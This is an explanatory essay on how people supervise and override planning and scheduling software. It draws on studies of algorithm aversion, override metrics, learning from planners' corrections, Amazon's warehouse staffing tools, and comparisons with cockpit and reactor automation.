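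Giving people a little control can make them more willing to use an algorithm. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. People chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, which improved their accuracy. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but did not need much.

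A firm could apply this by letting planners move a job slightly instead of making them accept or reject a whole schedule. Limiting how much people can change a forecast also limits the damage they can do, but moving one job by ten minutes can make a plumber late for every later job. The software would therefore have to check the rest of the schedule after each change, as MAPGEN did when planners dragged an activity. Being able to adjust the plan might also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm, because it gives them a sense of control whether or not the plan is good.

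It is not always clear that a rejected plan was good. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues examined this problem in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, using a simulated aircraft carrier deck at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On real carriers, experienced officers replanned launches and landings without computer aid. The researchers interviewed more than two dozen naval personnel and condensed their answers into nine rules of thumb, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and dealing immediately with an emergency that endangers a pilot.

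The researchers then simulated three kinds of trouble, such as a broken catapult or an aircraft leaking fuel. An operator made a new schedule either by hand, following the rules, or with an optimization program. They ran each method thirty times per scenario. The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the program on three, with no clear difference on the other three. Most differences were small, and total time never differed by much more than a minute.

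In one scenario, twenty aircraft were returning and one had a fuel leak. The rules moved that aircraft forward eleven places in the landing order. The program moved it forward only one place, which was enough to land it safely in the simulation, and completed the whole operation in 54.4 minutes, compared with 55.5 under the rules. An officer who rejected the program's plan would have made a typical run about a minute longer but left a much larger margin against a rare accident. Thirty runs are too few to tell whether that margin justifies the extra minute.

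The most complex scenario took 45.9 minutes with the rules and 47.2 with the program. The program had changed the landing position of almost every aircraft, and each change caused a slight delay that its model left out. An officer who distrusted so many changes would have been right, even judging by time alone. However, nobody in this study had to detect a bad plan, and a single operator applied the rules in a simulation that the researchers had built without published data on deck operations. The results therefore provide evidence about the quality of the plans, but little about how well officers would check them.

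### Why the number of overrides is misleading

Counting overrides is a poor way for a company to measure how well its planners check plans. Suppose planner A reviews 200 plans, of which 4 are seriously flawed. A catches half of the flawed plans and needlessly changes 10% of the 196 sound ones. That makes about 22 changes, of which 2 were needed. The table compares A with three other planners.

| Planner | Flawed plans caught | Flawed plans missed | Sound plans changed | Total overrides |
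|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Planners A, B and C overrode the same number of plans, although B caught every flaw and C caught none. Planner D overrode a third as many as A and did better in both respects. If the company set a target of 22 overrides, D would have to override fifteen more plans, almost all of them sound. If it rewarded low numbers instead, planners would score best by approving everything.

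The share of overrides that were needed is also a poor measure, because flawed plans are rare. Only 9% of A's changes were needed. Even a planner who caught all four flaws and changed just 2% of the sound plans would make about eight changes, half of them needless. This is one reason overrides can lose money on average, as the car-parts merchants' did, while a few are extremely valuable.

Whether A's oversight is worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $M$ be the cost of carrying out a flawed plan and $c$ the cost of a needless change, and suppose that a planner who catches a flaw repairs it completely. Without any oversight, the four flawed plans cost $4M$. With planner A, the cost is

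$$2M + 20c,$$

which is lower only if $M > 10c$. If a needless change wastes £50 of driving, a flawed plan has to cost more than £500 before A's changes save money. Checking takes time too. At six minutes per plan, A spends twenty hours on the 200 plans, or ten hours for each flaw caught.

To estimate the share of flaws that a planner catches, the company must also know about the flaws the planner missed. Some of these will show up when the plan fails. Four flawed plans are too few to judge anyone by, because a planner who catches half of all flaws in the long run will still catch all four or none of them one time in eight.

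Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gave every participant the same AI-generated plans, some with deliberate mistakes. The researchers chose mistakes that could plausibly come from a misread requirement or incomplete reasoning, so that participants had to evaluate the plan to find them. A company could similarly slip twenty plans with known flaws into a year's work and withdraw any that a planner approved.

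Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often on purpose to keep its operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Planners who expect planted errors might likewise change sound plans more often. Planting errors also tests only whether planners notice the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. For example, a schedule that sends Ben to two customers at once would test whether the dispatcher reads the schedule, but not whether anyone checks the shelf for valves.

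### Explanations, comparisons and planning first

Software designers often try to improve oversight by explaining more, and in factory scheduling it seems to matter a great deal what they explain. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, studied how people repair machine-built schedules. They distinguish understanding the result, which requires a schedule laid out as the human scheduler expects, from understanding the algorithm that produced it. Schedulers needed an understandable result to perform well, and having one also limited their complacency. Trying to understand the algorithm led to poor performance because it took so much effort.

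For the plumbing firm, this favours a familiar timeline with a note beside the drain job that the customer is out until eleven. An explanation of how the software searched through possible schedules would help the dispatcher little. Even a clear timeline would not reveal the missing valve, but a list of the facts the schedule depends on, such as "two valves in stock", would at least tell the dispatcher what to check.

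Giving reasons for a recommendation doesn't necessarily make people check it. Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues, in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, gave 90 people traffic-route problems and AI recommendations, but gave only some of them reasons for the recommendations. Reasons lowered one component of people's potential for complacency, using the system to lighten their workload, but not the other, neglecting to monitor it.

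Showing several plans might also help. Layton and colleagues suggest displaying the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They didn't test this, and they warn that people may consider only the displayed routes and not notice that all of them are poor. In their third case, most pilots with the automatic suggestion had looked at routes in more than one direction, but some still rejected the better one because of a single patch of turbulence. A comparison is more likely to help if the planner applies the same criteria to every plan.

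Planners can also compare a new plan with the current one. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a display for the MIT carrier-deck software that shows each aircraft's current schedule directly above the proposed one. The operator can quickly see what would change and has to approve it. Naval personnel reviewed the display, but the researchers had not yet been able to run in-depth usability tests with experts. An error in both schedules would be easy to miss on such a display because it would not show up as a change.

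The flight experiment gives some support to having people plan before consulting the software, since pilots who drew their own routes thought more about uncertainty. But their routes were sometimes wasteful. In the second case, four of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool flew south around a storm and into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the pilots in this group had never opened the wind map. Nineteen of the twenty pilots with suggestions went north. In the third case, one pilot who was sketching chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one. A suggestion shown after the sketch might have prevented these mistakes, but Layton and colleagues didn't test that sequence.

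Planning first also means doing much of the work twice. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. Planners with hours to spare can do some of this extra work, though they may resent it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures to stop people from accepting AI suggestions too readily have worked, but have often made the tools harder to use and users less satisfied. *Plan-Then-Execute* adds that people won't want an assistant that takes more effort to control than the task itself.

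The time spent making rough plans is easier to justify if planners make them only where a mistake would be most serious. If a rough plan takes twenty minutes, making one for each of 200 plans would take about 67 hours, but the ten riskiest would take only three hours and twenty minutes. The planner has to choose those ten before seeing the software's version, for instance by picking the ones where a mistake could leave a customer without heating over a weekend.

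## What can software learn from planners' corrections?

A correction to today's plan doesn't improve tomorrow's unless someone also changes what the software works from. If the plumbing firm's dispatcher finds the same fault in the schedule every Tuesday, fixing it once would take less work than correcting it each week. The dispatcher can do that by typing in a new constraint, or a program can do it by learning from a log of past corrections.

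### From a correction to a new rule

For each correction, the log needs to record the plan the software proposed, the planner's change, the reason for it, and what happened afterwards. Suppose the software gives a radiator job to Ben, and the dispatcher gives it to Ana without recording a reason. The table lists some possible reasons.

| Why the dispatcher chose Ana | Kind of reason | What the software should change |
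|---|---|---|
| Ben's van has broken down | Fact about today | Ben's availability until the van is back |
| Ben is slow with old radiators | Lasting fact | Ben's expected time for such jobs |
| The customer likes Ana better | Preference | A penalty for sending anyone else to this customer |
| Ana did all the radiators before Ben joined | Habit | Nothing |
| The dispatcher misread the rota and thought Ben was off | Mistake | Nothing |

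If the log doesn't record the reason, the entry looks the same in all five cases. A program that treats the swap as a preference will keep Ben away from this customer long after the van is back on the road. The outcome doesn't show why the dispatcher made the swap either, because Ana may finish on time whatever the reason was.

When the reason for a correction is known, the update can be simple arithmetic. In the earlier example of weights, a schedule that ends after 240 minutes with 90 of driving scores the same as one that ends after 280 with 60 when the weight $w$ on driving time is $4/3$. If the software proposes the first and the dispatcher prefers the second to save fuel, $w$ must be greater than $4/3$. The next day, the dispatcher rejects a schedule of 290 minutes with 50 of driving in favor of one of 250 with 70, because the extra saving in fuel isn't worth the delay, so $w$ must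 be less than 2. The software can now use a value between $4/3$ and 2.

Predictions can change in a similar way. A common rule moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result. For example, if the software allows two hours for each boiler and one takes three, a rule that moves the estimate by a fifth of the difference will allow two hours and twelve minutes for the next boiler. But if a boiler takes longer for a reason specific to it, such as the fitted cupboard, the software should change the time for that boiler only.

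### Learning from the jobs passed over

Planners can't always give a reason, even when they have a good one. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) point out that experts often have difficulty describing how they decide. Their method learns by observing an expert's choices instead.

Each time an expert picks one of several waiting tasks, the program compares it with each of the others. For example, if Ana is free at ten and three jobs are waiting, the program compares the chosen job with the other two.

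| Job | Hours until deadline | Minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 2 | 20 |
| Tap | 6 | 5 |
| Radiator | 5 | 10 |

The dispatcher sends her to the pipe. The pipe's deadline is four hours closer than the tap's, and the drive is fifteen minutes longer. The program stores this difference, $(-4, +15)$, as an example of a preferred job, and the reverse, $(+4, -15)$, as an example of one passed over. It does the same for the pipe and the radiator. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then looks for a rule that separates the two kinds.

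A very simple classifier might give each job the score

$$s = -(\text{hours until deadline}) - 0.1 \times (\text{minutes of driving}).$$

The pipe scores −4, the radiator −6 and the tap −6.5. A standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The gap of 2.5 between the pipe and the tap gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2.5})$, or about 92%, that the dispatcher will prefer the pipe. Training adjusts the weights until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The program can then make its own schedule by repeatedly ranking the waiting jobs and taking the top one.

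The method needs few examples partly because each schedule yields many comparisons. An expert who schedules twenty waiting jobs one by one passes over nineteen the first time, eighteen the second and so on, which makes 190 comparisons from one schedule and 2,850 from fifteen, though many of them overlap. After training on fifteen schedules for an artificial set of routing and scheduling problems, the method picked the same action as the demonstrator up to 95% of the time. It still worked when demonstrators chose wrongly in as many as 20% of cases.

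That tolerance covers occasional errors, such as a dispatcher misreading the rota, but not habitual ones. If a dispatcher always sends Ana to radiators for no good reason, the program will learn to do the same. The program also can't learn from a feature that nobody recorded. If the dispatcher chose the pipe because the customer sounded desperate on the phone, the program will attribute the choice to the deadline.

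The method was also tested on two sets of decisions by working professionals, one of which involved assigning defences to missiles approaching ships. Trained on fifteen perfect schedules, the program beat the average expert in a statistically significant share of the scenarios. But this training required someone to know which schedules were perfect. That is possible in a missile-defence exercise, which can be scored, but few dispatchers ever find out whether a given schedule was the best one available.

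The other test took place in a Boston hospital, where the program recommended how to use rooms, staff and equipment. Nurses and doctors accepted 90% of its high-quality recommendations. An earlier scheduling assistant, PTIME, asked office workers detailed questions about when they liked to hold meetings. After about ten years of development, the workers accepted only 60% of its suggestions. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 90% covers only high-quality recommendations and the jobs were so different. Acceptance also measures whether people agree with a recommendation, which may be a poor guide to how patients fared.

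Imitation alone doesn't guarantee a good schedule, so Gombolay and colleagues added a conventional optimizer. It divides the possible schedules into groups, works out the best result each group could contain, and discards any group that cannot beat the best schedule found so far. Starting with a good schedule lets it discard far more groups. Starting from the learned schedule, the optimizer found the best missile-defence plan up to 9.5 times faster than a leading optimizer did without it. It also worked on problems with twice as many variables as any in the training examples. This arrangement suits learning from planners who make mistakes, because a bad habit can slow the search but can't make the final plan worse by the written objective. It doesn't help when the planners were right to depart from a flawed written objective.

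### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Software that gives advice also has to learn how often people follow it. Two papers from 2026 treat this as part of the planning problem.

Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, judge a recommendation by what people do after receiving it. If $r$ is the recommendation, $a$ the action taken and $\ell(a)$ its cost, the software should minimize

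$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid r)}[\ell(a)],$$

the average cost of the actions that follow the advice. The best advice may then differ from the best action. Suppose Ben can reach a job by a narrow lane in 20 minutes, by the ring road in 25 or by the high street, his usual route, in 40. He takes the lane on 30% of the days when the software recommends it and the ring road on 80% of the days when it recommends that, and otherwise he drives down the high street. Recommending the lane gives an average of 34 minutes, and recommending the ring road gives 28.

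One algorithm learns from past records how people respond to recommendations, with random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in those records. In simulations of drivers following another car, it did better than a recommendation that ignored compliance. Given an upper limit on how often people disregard advice, the software can rule out some recommendations before using any records.

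The other paper, *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is about evacuation routes. The software recommends a route to each group of travellers, who either follow it or take a familiar one instead. It estimates the chance of compliance from the routes people take, using factors such as the difference in travel time, how familiar the route is and how well earlier advice worked out. A slow diversion can therefore make travellers less likely to follow the next one, as well as delaying them. In simulations on a highway network in eastern Massachusetts, the method produced lower average costs than shortsighted methods, even when those methods were given the true compliance rates from the start.

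When the recommended route is also the traveller's usual route, the software learns nothing about compliance, because the traveller would have gone that way anyway. Similarly, a dispatcher's decision to approve or reject a schedule gives evidence about their trust in the software only if the schedule differs from the one they would have drawn up.

A company that wants to learn from planners' overrides often doesn't know what the rejected plan would have cost. Both papers avoid this problem. Ma and colleagues give their software the cost of every possible action in advance, and Guo and colleagues' software has a model of how traffic builds up on each road. In both cases, the software mainly has to learn how people respond.

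### Outcomes that nobody sees

The log has no outcome for a plan that the planner replaced, though some of these outcomes can be recovered. After an override, the software's predictions are much easier to check than its decisions. When the software allows two hours for a boiler repair and the dispatcher changes that to three, the actual repair time shows which estimate was closer. But if the dispatcher changes who goes, or in what order, the result of the new plan is little help in judging the old one.

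The gap also affects what planners can learn about the software. de Véricourt and Gurkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if the biopsy is done.

The model makes several assumptions. A known share $p$ of patients need the biopsy. Doctor and machine each form a yes-or-no opinion, and for patients in the same condition their errors are independent. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor knows the error rates of both types but not which type this machine is. These rates never change. The doctor weighs both opinions and does whatever seems best for the present patient, so never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. Finally, the doctor updates their belief about the machine only after a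 biopsy. If $b$ is the probability the doctor gives to the better type, each biopsy changes the odds by

$$\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} = \frac{b_{t-1}}{1-b_{t-1}} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{opinion} \mid \text{condition, better type})}{\Pr(\text{opinion} \mid \text{condition, worse type})}.$$

Suppose the better type of machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the worse type flags 70% and 30%. A correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29, and a false alarm divides them by three, so one false alarm cancels more than four correct flags. If 20% of patients are ill and the doctor always obeys a machine of the better type, 1,000 patients will produce 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms, or little more than two correct flags per false alarm. The doctor therefore ends up convinced that the machine is the worse type. With these error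 rates, this happens whenever fewer than about 33% of patients are ill.

A doctor who decides alone, but notes each time what the machine advised, always learns eventually whether the machine is better. The doctor's own biopsies include patients whom the machine would have left alone, so they test its negative opinions too. Most supervisors sometimes decide alone and sometimes defer to the machine. A doctor who trusts the machine lets it decide, sees its false alarms and loses trust. The doctor then goes back to deciding alone, finds that the machine was often right and trusts it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the machine is better and the illness is rare enough. If the machine is worse and the illness is common enough, the doctor's belief does settle, but possibly on the wrong answer.

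The last assumption causes part of the trouble. In the example, the better machine leaves 740 of 1,000 patients unflagged, and the worse one would leave 620. A doctor who also counted the unflagged patients would identify the better machine without any extra biopsies. Real supervisors may well neglect these counts, but a company can keep them automatically. Real error rates are also rarely known or constant, which makes learning harder than in the model.

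*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a summary from ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, concludes that supervisors may regularly override a machine because they have had no chance to learn, not because they dislike machines. For example, a planner who rejects every schedule with a tight handover will never see one succeed.

### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon had the same problem in its warehouses. Business Insider reported in July 2026 that managers were bypassing software that recommends where employees should work. According to IT之家, Amazon's internal plans were to use the software in dozens of North American warehouses and save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to one internal document, Amazon could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Shopifreaks quotes another document as stating that "hard enforcement is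 the end goal for 2026." Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations, and it counted fewer manual changes to staffing as one measure of success.

The managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in packages, moved people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle employees. One reported that the software's staffing changes sent packages round the building again when they should have been processed the first time. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, a manager asked for it to be switched off at once and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes. That probably helped the warehouse, but the override was made without a reason being given.

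Some managers also made overrides to keep more people in their own area and protect its output. Such an override may help one department but hurt the building as a whole. Neither the managers' messages nor the number of overrides can show how common this was.

Amazon said the report's premise was wrong. It said it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers remained responsible for staffing, and that the messages came from a few managers in a channel set up to collect feedback. It also disputed an internal projection of $193 million in annual savings, which came from hypothetical models, as Shopifreaks had reported in June.

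The internal document had a point, since Amazon never sees the results of the staffing plans that managers reject. But if Amazon enforced the software's plans everywhere, it would lose the results of the managers' plans instead, and it still couldn't tell which were better. Amazon can also check some of the software's work without enforcement. For example, a forecast that package volume will stay low for the next hour is right or wrong whatever the manager does. And fewer manual changes wouldn't be a sign of success if the software had blocked them.

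Amazon had tried something similar before. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that from about 2014 the company had flown the people who planned staffing on spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another. Planners would not have thought to mention that employees must be assigned in whole numbers, because it was obvious to them.

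In spring 2019 Amazon executives told the managers of a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, software that updated its recommendations every fifteen minutes. The managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly told to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it." At first the software overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and back again a couple of hours later. Shobe thought his own team did better. The software improved over time, and Amazon moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona.

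This shows that software can get better when people let its plans run, and that the warehouse has to live with the bad plans in the meantime. It doesn't show that holding back overrides caused the improvement. The account gives no figures and no comparison with a similar warehouse where managers kept full control. Engineers could also have learned about the pointless shuffling from a manager's complaint. In 2026 managers were again complaining that staffing software overreacted to brief dips, so either the lesson didn't carry over to the newer tools or the fault is hard to remove.

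### Trials that keep managers involved

Amazon could evaluate its software by randomly choosing whether to follow the software or the manager in some of their disagreements, as the retail experiments did with merchants' overrides. Managers would record each objection and the reason for it before anyone knew the result. The software's recommendation would go ahead anyway on a random quarter of shifts, and the manager's decision would stand on the others. Most of the day's staffing would be unaffected because the manager and the software already agree on it.

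Amazon should choose whole shifts at random, because moving four people from packing to sorting changes the work in both areas. For the same reason, it should compare the output of the whole building, which would also expose managers who were only protecting their own area.

Managers could still veto recommendations that were dangerous or would obviously fail. The analysis must then keep the vetoed shifts in their randomly assigned groups, because dropping them would remove the worst recommendations from the software's record and make the software look better than it is.

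If Amazon didn't want to overrule anyone, it could vary how easy the advice is to follow. On half of the shifts, chosen at random, the recommended moves would go ahead unless the manager cancelled them. On the other half they would need the manager's approval. Suppose managers follow 80% of the recommendations in the first group and 40% in the second, and the building handles 102 and 100 packages per hour of labour. The estimated effect of following the advice is

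$$\frac{102 - 100}{0.8 - 0.4} = 5$$

packages per hour. This assumes that the change in procedure affects output only through the advice managers follow, and that it doesn't lead any of them to follow less of it. The estimate also covers only the recommendations on which the procedure changed the manager's mind. It gives no information about those that managers reject either way, and these may be the cases where they know most. Only the trial with random enforcement would reach them.

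The recorded reasons would help engineers decide whether to change the software. If managers usually did better than the software when they wrote that a dip in packages was temporary, the software should wait longer before it moves people. If their objections about urgent work made no difference to the results, the software may already handle urgency well enough. Both conclusions depend on accurate counts of who worked where, so given the reports of hidden hours, the trial would need a staff count that managers can't edit.

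## How does this differ from supervising a cockpit or a reactor?

A dispatcher checking next month's schedule has time to phone a customer and come back to it later, while a pilot or reactor operator may have only seconds to act. In *Allocating Functions to Human and Algorithm in Scheduling*, Van Wezel, Cegarra and Hoc (2010) argue that planning needs its own approach. Research on function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, has concentrated on nuclear plants, air traffic control and similar work, where people decide under time pressure and mistakes can be dangerous. Developers of planning algorithms, by contrast, automate as much as possible and generally ignore the person who will use the result. Van Wezel and colleagues propose a model that takes account of how planners think and how they cooperate with the software.

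### Rules for dividing the work

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the best-known rule for dividing work between people and machines, a list written for air traffic control. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines are better at working fast, repeating tasks and calculating. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), by Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues who work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviews 123 later works. Few of these cite the list, but most keep a version of it in which machines detect and identify things and people make the decisions.

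Planning software often reverses that division. The plumbing firm's program decides who goes where, and the plumbers and the dispatcher notice when a boiler job is taking too long. A rule that reserves decisions for people would leave such software with little to do.

Van Wezel and Jorna (2008), in *Cognition, tasks and planning*, used a different standard to decide what to automate in their shunting prototype for Netherlands Railways. Their procedure, taken from research on decision aids, splits a problem into parts, estimates the effort of solving each part by hand and with software, and automates the parts where software would save the most effort. For example, a planner might need six minutes to find a route across the station by hand but two minutes with software, including the time to check it. Deciding which train can skip the wash might take one minute by hand, but explaining the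 circumstances to a program might take three. In this case, the software should find the route and the planner should decide about the wash.

That standard would be useless for a reactor's emergency shutdown, which has to happen quickly whether or not it saves anyone effort. Dickerson and colleagues instead start by asking whether safety requires complete automation and whether complete automation is achievable. In the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), an international group of experts had already concluded that no single formula could determine how to divide tasks between people and machines. They recommended automating tasks that are rigidly prescribed, tedious or stressful, and leaving the operator as a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected.

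Planning jobs also differ from one another. Wiers and van der Schaaf, in *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks*, conclude that the best division of work between scheduler and software depends on the type of production unit. The chemical company's planners could usually choose when to start a task, but a dispatcher on a weekend of burst pipes has much less choice and in that respect is more like a control-room operator.

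### Who senses, who acts and how long they have

The table compares typical arrangements. Individual cases can differ a good deal, especially in the time available.

| | Cockpit on autopilot | Reactor control room | Loosely coupled planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who senses the state | Sensors, with pilots watching the instruments | Sensors, with operators watching the instruments | People, who report to the software |
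| Who acts | The autopilot, or the pilots once they take over | Automatic systems first, then operators | The workers who receive the plan |
| Time to intervene | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for a shutdown, minutes to hours afterwards | Usually hours to months |
| Can people undo an error? | Only while height and speed allow | They can restart a reactor, but cannot repair melted fuel | Usually, until the work starts |
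| How an error shows | Alarms and instruments, though some errors are silent | Alarms and instruments, though some errors are silent | Often only when the work goes wrong |
| Result of doing nothing | The aircraft follows its last settings, or nobody is flying it if the autopilot has disconnected | The fuel still produces heat after a shutdown and needs cooling | The existing plan stays in force, right or wrong |

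The last row shows why planners can be fairly relaxed about a software crash. If the plumbing firm's program stops at nine, Ana and Ben still have today's schedule on their phones, and the dispatcher can plan tomorrow by hand. An aircraft has no such schedule to follow when its autopilot disconnects. The drawback is that a wrong plan also stays in force until someone changes it.

Van Wezel and Jorna add that operators plan their own tasks, whereas planners typically plan the tasks of others, so findings about operators need careful consideration before being applied to planners. For example, a pilot who sets the wrong altitude is in the aircraft, while a dispatcher who allows too little time for a boiler may never hear about it unless Ana complains.

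### Three failures and their timing

In many reactors, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils separate, clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side. In the response Dickerson and colleagues describe, the protection system will probably shut the reactor down based on its sensor readings, and if it fails to, an operator does so. The operators then follow a written procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator. They stop its main water supply, close its steam and drain valves, and redirect the auxiliary water supply to the other steam generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone having to control it.

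The official timeline of the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 shows how much the time available to operators can vary within one event. The reactor shut down automatically about eight seconds after the main water supply to its steam generators failed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators took two hours and 22 minutes to close a backup valve on the same line. A lamp in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Cummings and Thornburg, in *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, blame the accident mainly on operators misunderstanding sensor data on an overwhelmingly complex panel. The shutdown was too fast for people to handle, but for more than an hour the operators could probably have saved the fuel by closing the backup valve, if they had known it was necessary.

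On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots knew immediately that it had. According to the French accident investigators, the pilots' inputs took the aircraft outside its safe range of flight in less than a minute. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

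Cockpit automation can also go wrong without disconnecting. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009 after a faulty height sensor led the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to reduce thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that only one indication, the word "RETARD" on the main flight displays, referred to the incorrect mode. The board concluded that the crew could not have understood the signals with the knowledge they had. Amelink argues that automation adds couplings to a system and can make it more complex for the person in charge. In this case, it coupled engine power to a height sensor.

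Suppose the plumbing firm services a school's boilers every June, and in January someone types an interval of 24 months instead of 12. The software moves the next service from this June to June of next year. The dispatcher reads the schedule in February and sees nothing wrong, because the timeline doesn't show that a job is missing. Correcting the interval would take ten seconds, and the firm has five months to do it. June passes, the boilers keep running, and nobody reports a problem. The error may stay hidden until the school asks about its service or a boiler fails in winter. If neither happens, Ana will arrive seventeen months after the typing error and may still not notice that she is a year late.

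The pilots of Flight 447 knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had less than a minute to respond well. The plumbing firm has months to respond, but may take more than a year to discover that it needs to. Although the reactor at Three Mile Island shut down in eight seconds, the accident resembled the plumbing firm's case in that the operators had time to respond but lacked the right information.

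### The software's link and the slack in the work

An aircraft about to land shows most of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. It cannot stop in the air, and the crew must prepare it in a fixed order, although they can abandon the landing and go round again if they act early enough. The school's boiler service shows none of these signs, because it can wait a week, swap places with another job, or go to a different plumber with a gas licence.

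Perrow compared systems by their coupling and complexity. The table below instead compares them by the slack in the process and the software's link to that process, because a planner has to deal with both.

| | Little slack in the work | Plenty of slack in the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Software senses and acts directly** | Automatic reactor shutdown; autothrottle during landing | Perseverance's On Board Planner moving a film of dust devils |
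| **People carry information in or plans out** | A hospital's operating list that staff update by phone | The school's boiler services; a rover route that engineers check before sending |

The bottom left cell is the most difficult for planning software, because staff have neither fast feedback nor much time. Better software alone won't help much. The hospital can connect the program to live records or add slack, such as an operating room kept free for emergencies.

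Some cases don't fit in one cell. The Midwest grid operator's state estimator read measured power flows directly in 2003, but it depended on staff for the status of some lines and issued no commands. The grid also had less slack after each line failed, so the same phone call was more urgent at 15:30 than at noon. Even a tightly linked reactor has some slack. Dickerson and colleagues note that in many operating reactors the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, which prevents a runaway reaction and gives operators time to deal with the cause.

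Critics of Perrow object that his categories are hard to measure. He offers no unit of coupling, and two careful people could classify the same hospital differently depending on whether they are thinking of hip replacements, which can wait a week, or burst appendixes, which can't. The reasoning can also become circular, because almost any process looks tightly coupled after an accident in which a delay proved fatal.

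Times are easier to compare than degrees of coupling. Let $S$ be the time from an error to serious harm, $d$ the time people take to discover the error, and $r$ the time they take to correct it. They prevent the harm if

$$d + r < S.$$

For the school's missed service, $S$ is five months and $r$ is ten seconds, so the outcome depends on $d$. For Flight 447, $d$ was close to zero, and the difficulty was choosing the right response within $S$. A planner can use the inequality to decide whether to spend money on faster discovery or faster repair, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, since nobody knows $S$ for a failure they haven't imagined.

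### Does more automation make failures worse?

Studies of cockpits and control rooms often find that automation helps until it fails, and that people then perform worse than if they had relied on it less. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or also took over a later one.

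The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated. They then calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls with the rank. Suppose operators score 60 with no automation, 75 with some and 70 with a lot. In two of the three possible pairs the more automated version does better, and in one it does worse, so

$$\tau = \frac{2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.33.$$

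A value of 1 would mean that the score improved with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it worsened with every increase. The table shows the average values.

| Outcome as automation increased | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| People's workload | −0.24 (could be chance) |
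| Situation awareness, or people's grasp of what is going on | −0.29 |

The first result is much firmer than the second, which rests on only nine experiments. The measure, $\tau$, also gives only the direction of a change, not its size. If performance fell by 1% at every step, $\tau$ would be −1, just as it would be if performance collapsed. So a company can't use these figures to work out whether the daily benefit of more automation outweighs the damage in a rare failure.

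The losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Planning software chooses actions, so planners have some reason to worry. But it has no clear place on this scale. An alarm automates the first stage, and an autopilot automates all four. Loosely coupled planning software automates the third stage, choosing actions, while people gather much of the information and carry out the plan. The meta-analysis included no experiment that traded automation at an early stage for automation at a later one, and the researchers thought such systems were impossible to rank.

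The type of failure matters too. The second row of the table concerns a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. Planning software can break down, but more often it keeps running and produces a bad plan. The flight-planning experiment, in which some pilots chose the eastern route between two storms, was much smaller but is better evidence about bad plans.

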